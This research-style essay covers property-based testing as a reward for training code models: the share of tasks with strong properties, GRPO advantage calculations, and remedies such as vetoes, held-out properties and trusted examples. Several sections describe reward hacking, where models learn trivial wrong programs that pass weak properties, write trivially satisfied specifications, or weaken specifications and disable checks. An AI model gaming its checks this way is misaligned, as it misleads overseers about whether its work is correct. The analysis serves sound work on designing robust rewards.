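One of the 11 bugs was in `fib`. The property required only that the result isn't negative, which a function that always returns 0 would satisfy. The reference solution returned correct numbers but was extremely slow. The generator tried inputs up to 100, while the examples stopped at 35, so only the property test timed out. This counts as a bug found by the property, but any property run on those inputs would have found it.

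### Contest problems

Contest sites judge most programs by comparing their output with a stored output. If a problem accepts several answers, the site needs a *checker*, a program that examines the submitted answer. *CodeElo* (2025) reports that 30 of 100 randomly selected contest problems needed one. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at about a quarter for Codeforces, a large contest site. With a sample of 100, the *CodeElo* result is consistent with a true share of about 21% to 40%, which includes the *CodeContests+* figure.

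Many of these checkers also need a stored answer, so that quarter can't be taken as the share of contest problems with strong properties. Wang and colleagues give every checker the input, the program's output and the reference answer. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (2025), an earlier version of the PGS paper, uses the example of colouring a network so that no two neighbours have the same colour. That is easy to check, but a program that gives every point its own colour passes. If the task is to use as few colours as possible, the checker may need to compare the number of colours used with the number in the reference answer.

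Sites also use checkers to allow small differences from a stored answer. *AutoCode* (2025) lists decimal answers, which may differ slightly from the stored one, and problems that accept "YES" as well as "Yes". These checkers still compare the output with a stored answer, so a problem with its own checker doesn't necessarily have a complete property.

Many problems with a single right answer also have strong properties. A program that must print the prime factors of a number in ascending order has only one correct output, so a site can compare that output with the known answer. Checking that the printed numbers are prime, are in ascending order and multiply to the original number would work just as well, but counts of problems that need a checker leave this one out.

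*AuXSpec* reports the most optimistic figure for this kind of problem. Its pipeline produced a full postcondition and an executable version of it for 3,037 of 3,109 LeetCode problems, or 97.7%. Another model judged whether each postcondition described the right outputs or merely restated an algorithm. Experts then reviewed 300 of the problems and found errors in 21. Attempts to prove the solutions correct revealed another.

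So you can nearly always write down what counts as a correct answer to a LeetCode problem, but checking an output may still require solving the problem. In one of the paper's examples, *Count Number of Special Subsequences*, the task is to count the ways to pick some 0s, then some 1s, then some 2s from a list, in order, and the obvious check is to count them again.

The pipeline also violates the ban on reference solutions, because it took its expected outputs from them. A model used failed tests to repair its postconditions for up to 18 rounds, and only 34.8% of the problems passed every stage, including writing a solution, without repairs. Nobody knows how many of the 3,037 postconditions would have been right if the model had worked from the problem description alone. The 87% that He and colleagues report for contest problems may also include checks that rely on an oracle.

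### Which contest problems end up in datasets

Most public data for reinforcement learning on code comes from contests and practice sites, because these have many problems with known solutions. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 such problems are publicly available. Companies rarely publish what their models train on, so the mix in the largest training runs is unknown.

Problems with several right answers are probably less common in usable datasets than on the contest sites, because some researchers remove them. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) describes a 500-problem benchmark that excludes every problem that needs a checker, because comparing outputs would give inconsistent verdicts. This removes some of the problems for which properties work best.

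According to Wang and colleagues, three other large training sets, APPS, CodeContests and TACO, kept the problems but not the checkers. Each contains between 10,000 and 26,000 problems. Without a checker, a correct program counts as wrong if it returns a valid answer other than the stored one. When Wang and colleagues ran real contest submissions on 10,166 problems from CodeContests, the tests for more than 4,000 problems rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, so a model can learn little from those problems. The causes were missing checkers and invalid test inputs.

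Wang and colleagues had a language model write new generators for 11,690 of the problems and choose or write a checker for each. For a problem with one right answer, the checker is usually a ready-made comparison with the stored output. For problems with several right answers, the model's most common mistake was to write a checker that rejects correct ones. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) adds a second stage, in which a model reviews and repairs each new checker. This improved the pass rate by 27.5% on 700 problems that needed a new checker, so the first drafts must often have been faulty.

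In all these datasets, stored outputs from a reference solution still settle most verdicts.

### Functions in real projects

SWE-bench and its successors use tasks from real software projects. A model receives a bug report or feature request and changes the code, and the project's tests check whether the change works. Nobody seems to have sorted these tasks by their properties. Many would fail the basic conditions for property-based testing, because the bug depends on timing, an outside service or undocumented behaviour. Almost every task does have the property that everything unrelated to the request should keep working as before, but testing this means comparing the new code with the old, which makes the old code the oracle.

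The closest thing to a count for this kind of code is the list of functions that Zhang and Zhai left out of their benchmark. They sampled 297 Python functions and 234 Java functions, and looked for postconditions that reject every mutant:

| | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| A model's draft was enough | 135 (45%) | 141 (60%) |
| Experts completed it | 75 (25%) | 69 (29%) |
| Excluded | 87 (29%) | 24 (10%) |

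The share with a mutant-complete set is therefore 71% for Python and 90% for Java. Limits of the specification languages caused over half of the exclusions. For example, a Python function can return a sequence that can be read only once, so a postcondition that reads it would use it up. Other functions had effects that a postcondition can't check, such as writing a log or sending an email, and 23 were too complicated for the experts.

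These figures are too high to serve as a census result, for three reasons. The functions came from projects that the researchers could install and run automatically, which was 941 of 10,000, and they had to have a proper comment and thorough tests. The model and the experts could see the code and the mutants, so they knew exactly which errors to rule out. And a postcondition could repeat the program. One function computes the straight-line distance between two points. A draft required the result to be a decimal number, never negative, and zero exactly when the points are equal. A mutant that starts the sum of squares at 1 instead of 0 satisfies all of this whenever the points differ. The complete set adds the formula itself:

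```python
isclose(result, sqrt(sum((a - b) ** 2 for a, b in zip(x, y))))
```

A test can reject that mutant without the formula by checking that doubling all the coordinates doubles the distance. But a program that adds up the absolute differences without squaring them would also pass.

When GPT-5 saw only the comments and declarations, not the code of any function, it wrote a set of properties that rejected every mutant 18% of the time. The figure drops to 14% if the 111 functions that Zhang and Zhai excluded count as failures. The five models they tested also did worse on functions that depend on other code in the project. For Python, an average of 3.5% of their attempts were complete for such functions, compared with 9% for functions that need only standard libraries. For Java, the figures were 18.8% and 31.6%. Tasks like those in SWE-bench usually involve code that depends on other code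 in the project, so the share of them with strong properties is probably lower than the share for single functions.

Finding some property to test is much easier. The AI agent that Maaz and colleagues built searched 933 modules of 100 popular Python packages for properties that the documentation or the code supports. It filed 984 bug reports, each for a reported violation of such a property, covering 786 of the modules. So it found a property it could test in at least 84% of the modules.

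Many of the bug reports were mistaken. Maaz and colleagues had a model score the reports, drew 50 at random from the top 80%, and judged 28 to be real bugs and 16 to be worth reporting. Because the sample is small, the true rate of real bugs could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score on a revised scale, 18 were real. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about the sample of 50, with an agreement score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people who know the method well can't readily agree on whether a violated property is a bug, anyone taking a census will have trouble deciding which properties are sound.

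The `easter` function in the table is one of their cases. The agent tested that Easter falls on a Sunday, but the function returned other days for the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendars differ, though they agreed it was confusing. Another property revealed a real bug. A function that picks display colours must return a valid colour code, but its output lacked a closing bracket, and the maintainers merged a fix. However, a function that always returned the same valid colour would also have passed this test.

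### A rough range

For contest problems, the share can be split into two unknowns. Suppose a quarter of the problems accept several answers. Let $a$ be the share of those that a program can check from the input and output alone, and let $b$ be the share of the remaining problems with a complete set of properties that isn't a second solution. The overall share is

$$0.25a + 0.75b.$$

If $a$ is 50% and $b$ is 10%, the result is 20%. If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 30%, it is 45%. These inputs are guesses, since nobody has measured $a$ or $b$. A change in $b$ moves the result three times as much as the same change in $a$, and counting checkers does not help estimate $b$.

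Estimates of the share of single functions in real projects that have strong properties range from 14%, for a 2025 model working from documentation in one attempt, to 71% or 90%, for experts who can see the code and the errors. The share with complete sets of properties could be below even 14%, because a set that rejects about 25 mutants may still be incomplete. There is no comparable evidence for whole-repository tasks.

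A random sample of 400 tasks would be enough to estimate the share with strong properties to within about five percentage points, and 100 tasks would give it to within about ten. Most of the work would be in judging each task. One person would write properties from the description alone, and another would try to write a wrong program that satisfies them. *Beyond Superficial Tests*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, automates a version of the second step with an AI agent that writes wrong programs to fit a given property. The agent may miss wrong programs that do exist, so a count that relied on it would tend to overstate the share.

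## Properties as a reward for training code models

The simplest way to train on properties is to give a program a reward of 1 if it passes every property and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the programs a model writes for a task are correct, the properties are sound, and 30% of the wrong programs pass. Out of 1,000 programs, 500 correct ones and 150 wrong ones earn the reward, so 23% of the rewarded programs are wrong.

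Such a reward can still be useful. If training made the model write only programs that pass, without changing their relative proportions, the share of correct programs would rise from 50% to 77%. The other 23% would be incorrect but still receive the full reward, so more training on the same reward couldn't remove them.

### Eight programs for one task

In a common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes a group of programs for one task, and training compares each program's reward with the others. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use a variant with the same central formula:

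$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is a program's reward and $A_i$ is its *advantage*. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has eight programs, of which four are correct, two are wrong but pass, and two fail. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

| Programs | Reward | Advantage |
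|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong but passing | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 failing | 0 | −1.73 |

Wrong programs that pass the property checks get the same advantage as correct ones because the formula uses only the rewards, which are equal. Writing more programs per task doesn't help, since any new wrong program that passes also scores 1.

Once the model no longer writes programs that fail the property checks, all eight rewards in a group are 1 and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a group of four correct programs and four incorrect ones that pass the checks.

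On a hard task, wrong programs that pass the checks can outnumber correct programs from the start. With one correct program, five wrong programs that pass and two that fail, the six passing programs again get +0.58 each, but five of those rewards reinforce wrong programs. Training may then make the model worse at the task while its average reward rises.

### The simplest surviving program

When a model is rewarded for satisfying properties, the simplest wrong program that passes the checks may be the easiest thing to learn. Nearly the same program, such as one that returns its input unchanged, an empty list or 0, can pass for many tasks, so every reward for it strengthens the same habit. Correct programs differ from task to task, and the model has to work out each one.

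The closest evidence comes from the reverse task, in which the code is fixed and the model writes its specification. In *Re:Form* (2025), a specification earned a reward if a verifier could prove that the code met it. The model learned to write weak, trivially satisfied specifications, so the project added a reward for stronger ones. Huang and colleagues give no reward for a specification such as `ensures true`. Without that rule, an empty specification that passes verification could score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might need many updates to find useful specifications again.

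Giving partial credit for each property can make the problem worse. Suppose none of eight attempts at a sorting function is correct. Two return an empty list, which is in ascending order but isn't a permutation of the input, and the other six crash. If each property is worth half a point, the two empty-list programs score 0.5 and get an advantage of +1.73, three times what a correct program got in the table above.

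Partial credit can help, though, because when rewards are all or nothing, the model learns nothing from a group in which every program fails. Mehta and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, 43% of groups of eight will have equal rewards, and with a 5% chance, 66% will.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) examined rewards made of several parts. The scores for format and syntax rose quickly and levelled off early, while the score for running correctly stayed the lowest and least stable. Scores for properties such as "the result is an integer" could also rise quickly and level off early.

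### Correct programs that fail

An unsound property penalizes correct code. In the shop with the 10% discount, for example, a correct program violates the property that adding an item never lowers the total, while a program that leaves out the discount satisfies that property and all the general ones about refunds, negative prices and item order.

If four of eight programs are correct, two leave out the discount and two crash, the advantages are now:

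| Programs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 without the discount | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 crashing | 0 | −0.58 |

If a faulty property rejects code that correctly applies a discount, training would teach the model to ignore the discount. A tester can read the failed test and correct the property, but a training run may apply it thousands of times before anyone checks it.

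### Training runs with properties or specifications

Few published runs have used properties as a reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts their rewards into five types: execution (compiling and passing tests), similarity to a reference, retrieval, coverage and preference. It has no separate type for properties or metamorphic relations. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) builds a reward from metamorphic relations, but for reasoning about norms instead of code, and a solver supplies the right answers.

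The clearest example for ordinary code is the system that Kadam built. It trains a 32-billion-parameter model to use 12 Python libraries that the model barely knows, one library at a time. The reward rises in steps:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses, but an import fails | 0.1 |
| Stops with an error | 0.3 |
| Runs but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns a value of the right type | 0.7 |
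| Passes the property-based tests | 1 |

The tests are weak. They check such things as the type and shape of the output and whether the program gives the same result twice, with about four tests per public function. Even so, training on this reward helped a great deal. The full method in the table below also uses a curriculum, reusable patterns of library calls and extra rewards for concise code and for agreement among the model's own programs:

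| Tasks and scoring | Untrained | Reward above | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks, property-based tests | 28.5% | 52.7% | 61.4% |
| Tasks from official tutorials, reference outputs | 21.4% | 43.6% | 51.8% |

The second row is the better evidence, because neither the tasks nor the scoring came from the pipeline that produced the reward. Weak properties were probably enough because the untrained model hadn't learned the libraries, and most of its mistakes would have led to an error or a value of the wrong type, which the lower steps of the reward already penalise.

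Kadam also compared the output of programs that had passed the property-based tests with the reference output. The two matched in 95.4% of cases when the task needed a single library call, but in 76.6% when it needed a full program. So about 23% of the full programs that earned the top reward gave a different output, though some of those outputs may also be acceptable.

A formal specification is a set of properties that a verifier checks for every valid input, so no input generator can miss a case. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* uses one as a reward. The model receives the specification and writes the code and its proof. It earns up to 1 point for the share of the required conditions that the verifier can prove, and a 2-point bonus if the whole program verifies. To discourage cheating, the model loses 1 point and can't earn the bonus if it changes the specification,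 and it loses 3 points if it assumes what it should prove.

With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on unseen problems rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. With an all-or-nothing reward, the success rate on the first benchmark reached only 71.0%. Partial credit works because the list of conditions is fixed before the model starts, so the model can't earn points by proving something trivial. All these figures measure agreement with the specification, and earlier sections described how often published specifications are too weak.

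The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 verification tasks. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 if it changed the specification. The thesis defines a *hack rate* as the share of verified programs that passed by weakening the specification or switching off part of the check. After finding what it calls specification hacking, the project switched to a harder, filtered set of problems.

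### Tests written by the model

A model can also write ordinary tests, each with an input and an expected output, to serve as a reward. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write both programs and tests. Its method, CURE, has the model write 16 of each for every problem and runs every program on every test.

CURE needs trusted tests but no reference programs. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. A generated test gets a positive reward if every program that passes the trusted tests also passes it, and the reward grows with the number of wrong programs it rejects. If the test rejects any correct program, it loses points for each wrong program it accepts.

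After training on 4,500 contest problems, the share of problems that the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models solved at the first attempt rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and the share of their tests that were correct rose by 37.8 points. Wang and colleagues then trained another model using only tests written by a smaller trained model. The gains were similar to those from trusted tests, but the smaller model had learned from trusted tests. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of hidden dependence in another system, which needs only a description when in use but needed reference programs during training.

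Wang and colleagues also work out when generated tests favour correct programs. Let $u$ be the share of tests that are right, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and $b$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one, so it passes more tests on average than a wrong program if

$$u(1-a) > (1-u)b.$$

In one of their experiments, $a$ was 36.5% and $b$ was 9.1%, so at least 13% of the tests would have to be right. $b$ is low because a program passes a wrong test only by producing one particular wrong output, which few programs do. Wrong programs may satisfy an unsound property much more easily, as in the shop example. If $a$ were 70% and $b$ were 80%, at least 73% of the properties would have to be sound.

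The analysis also implies that enough tests will almost always rank a correct program above a wrong one, but this assumes the test results are independent. A program that always returns 0 will pass "the result is never negative" and many similar properties, so adding more of them doesn't help.

*ATGen* (2025) also trains a test writer and uses it to reward a code model. The code model received higher rewards with the trained test writer than with an untrained one, but the two wrote different tests, so the higher rewards alone don't show that its programs were better.

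### Reward models that need no tests

A *reward model* is a model that reads a program and gives it a score, without running it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained one on pairs of programs for the same problem, where one program had passed all the tests and the other had failed at least one. The pairs came from 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. They then trained two code models on the same problems with different rewards. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks:

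| Reward | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Passing the tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler did better than the tests it had learned from. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer scores, which can rank two programs that both pass or both fail. The two older reward models did worse than the tests.

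This kind of reward model can be used on problems without tests. When Zhu and colleagues added synthetic problems to bring the total to 44,000, the smaller model's score rose to 39.6, one point higher than with the original problems. The run with SkyworkRM collapsed before it finished.

When a task's properties are weak, a reward model has an important advantage because it can give a wrong program that passes them a lower score than a correct one. But its score is a prediction, while a counterexample to a sound property proves that a program is wrong. CodeScaler was also trained on contest problems, so its scores may be less reliable for code that handles refunds or payment services.

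### How the mix of tasks changes

Keeping only tasks with strong properties changes the mix of tasks a model trains on. Suppose a collection has 300 algorithmic tasks, 200 that read or write data formats, and 500 that involve business rules or outside services. If 60%, 70% and 5% of these, respectively, have strong enough properties, 345 tasks remain, and the last group's share falls from 50% to 7%. These percentages are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but any large difference between the categories would shift the mix towards those where strong properties are more common.

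Most of the training signal comes from tasks with strong properties, even if the trainer keeps the tasks with weak ones. Suppose half of a model's programs for a business task are correct and 95% of the wrong ones pass. Then 97.5% of all its programs pass. In 82% of groups of eight, every program passes, so the model learns nothing from those groups. If the properties rejected every wrong program, that would happen in fewer than 1% of groups.

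### The case for transfer

This matters less if what a model learns on algorithms and file formats helps it with other code. Mehta and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that training on a small set of coding tasks can have broad effects. In October 2026 they reported training Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them the model changes a real software project, and in the other 700 it works at a command line. Hidden tests grade the result. The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks:

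| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Each SWE-Marathon task is to build a complete system, which takes hours and is unlike anything in the training set. With only 20 tasks, the gain from one solved task to five isn't statistically significant by itself, but the combined result is.

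Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training and found that the model had become better at checking its own work, in some cases by testing properties. For example, when it had to write a decompressor without a reference program, it also wrote a compressor and checked that compressing and then decompressing data returned the original. To test a program that solves equations, it chose a solution and worked out the input that should produce it. The training set contained no compressors or equation solvers. A reward based on properties might encourage the same habit, since a model that checks its program against likely properties before submitting will score higher.

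Training on work other than programming can also improve a model's coding. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier study by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

### The case against

The 1,700 tasks were very different from sorting or parsing. Their descriptions listed many separate requirements, each with its own hidden checks, and the project tasks also had tests for behaviour that had to stay the same. Mehta and colleagues link each improvement to one of these features. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model met nearly all of them but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place.

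An algorithmic task with two short properties gives a model little practice in following a long list of requirements. Incomplete properties could even train the model to skip requirements, because omitting one that no property checks makes the program easier to write and does not lower the reward.

Xu and colleagues found that gains may not even carry over to similar problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on contest problems, using the few public example tests as the reward. Its success rate on those problems rose from 26.0% to 33.8%, but its average on three other collections of contest problems rose only from 13.8% to 14.3%. How far the gains carry over also depends on the reward, since a different one on the same training problems, described below, raised that average to 25.4%.

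The results for formal specifications are also mixed. The 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on programs in Rust, a language absent from its training, rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, still far below its 92.4% on similar exercises in a language it had trained on. In another experiment, the model had to fix a real project as well as prove a small program correct, and the share of issues it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But the project's own tests graded the fixes during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the specification alone. Without a separate model trained to complete proofs, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear trend during training.

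None of these studies trained a model only on tasks with strong properties and then tested it on business code. A direct experiment would train one model on such tasks and another on a broad mix, with the same number of tasks and the same computing time. Habits such as testing unusual inputs probably transfer, but practice with tasks like sorting can't teach a model a particular shop's rules, such as whether to round once per order or once per item.

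### Properties as a veto

A failed property tells a trainer more than a passed one, provided that the property is sound. One remedy is therefore to use properties only to rule programs out. Xu and colleagues did this with a different imperfect signal, agreement with the majority output of the model's own programs. Low agreement nearly always meant that a program was wrong, while full agreement often didn't mean that it was right. Their method ignores the better-scoring half of each group and penalises the rest. It also limits how random the model's output can become:

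| Training method, 4B model | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Agreement as an ordinary reward | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Penalties only, no limit on randomness | 25.7% | 39.4% |
| Penalties for the lower half, with the limit | 36.7% | 46.3% |

Penalties alone led to increasingly random output and eventually to collapse. They also don't remove programs that pass the checks, because making failing programs less likely makes all others more likely.

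A check that can only reject programs is therefore more useful when combined with evidence that can rank the programs that pass. Mehta and colleagues combine the two in one reward. A program that meets 3 of 12 new requirements gets a reward of 0.25, but one that meets all 12 and breaks one existing test gets 0. CodeScaler similarly gives 0 to code that doesn't parse and a positive score to all other code.

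A trainer could do the same with properties, giving 0 to any program that violates one and using a reward model's score for the rest. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for the four correct programs in the first table, 0.6 for the two survivors and 0 for the two failures. The advantages become +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so training no longer encourages the survivors. No published training run seems to have used this method. The properties would also have to be sound, because a faulty one would give 0 to correct programs whatever their other scores.

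### A minimum strength for each task

Another remedy is to admit a task only if its properties reject a large enough share of wrong programs. That share depends on how often the model is right. To keep wrong programs below 5% of those rewarded, the properties must reject about 95% of wrong programs if the model is right half the time, but 99.4% if it is right only 10% of the time. The trainer should measure the rejection rate on the model's own wrong programs, not only on mutants, and measure it again as the model changes.

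An easier test, which needs no correct program, is to run a few trivial programs before training, such as ones that return 0, an empty list or the input unchanged. If an incorrect one passes every property, the task needs better properties. This test catches the incorrect programs that a model is most likely to learn, but not subtler ones.

Discarding weak tasks can be worthwhile even if far fewer remain. With tests as the reward, Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.0 after training on the 24,000 verified problems, compared with 33.5 and 35.4 after training on two larger synthetic collections. The problems also differed, so better tests may not explain the whole gap. A strict threshold also makes the mix of tasks more lopsided, unless the trainer can strengthen the tasks that fail it, for example by asking for a certificate along with the answer.

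### Hidden properties

If a model can see the properties, it can write a program that satisfies them and ignores the rest of the task. Hiding the properties prevents the model from targeting them directly, and Mehta and colleagues believe it also encouraged their model to test its own work against the full description. But training can still reward an incorrect program that passes the hidden properties. If returning an empty list earns a reward often enough, the model can learn to do so without knowing why it works.

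Hidden properties are more useful if they are left out of the reward. A trainer can hold some out and measure what share of rewarded programs pass them. If the reward keeps rising while this share falls, the model is probably learning to write incorrect programs that pass the rewarded properties. Held-out properties may have the same gaps as the rewarded ones if the same author wrote both, so a better check uses a different kind of evidence. Kadam, for example, compared the outputs of rewarded programs with reference outputs.

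### A few trusted examples

Adding a few known answers takes little effort and can catch many of the wrong programs that pass the property checks. In the calculation at the start of this section, 30% of wrong programs passed. If a trusted example catches half of those, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong falls from 23% to 13%. If three examples each catch half of the wrong programs that remain, it falls to 3.6%. Real examples catch some of the same programs, so the benefit will usually be smaller. The choice of example also matters. An order of exactly $100 tests whether the shop's discount starts at the right amount, while an order of $200 doesn't.

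Properties and examples each catch wrong programs that the other misses. A model can learn to recognise a visible example and return the stored answer, but a program that does only this will usually fail a property on random inputs. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the property that the output is in ascending order, but fails the example `sort([2, 1]) == [1, 2]`. Including examples means the reward needs an oracle, but supplying three answers per task is much less work than writing a full test suite.
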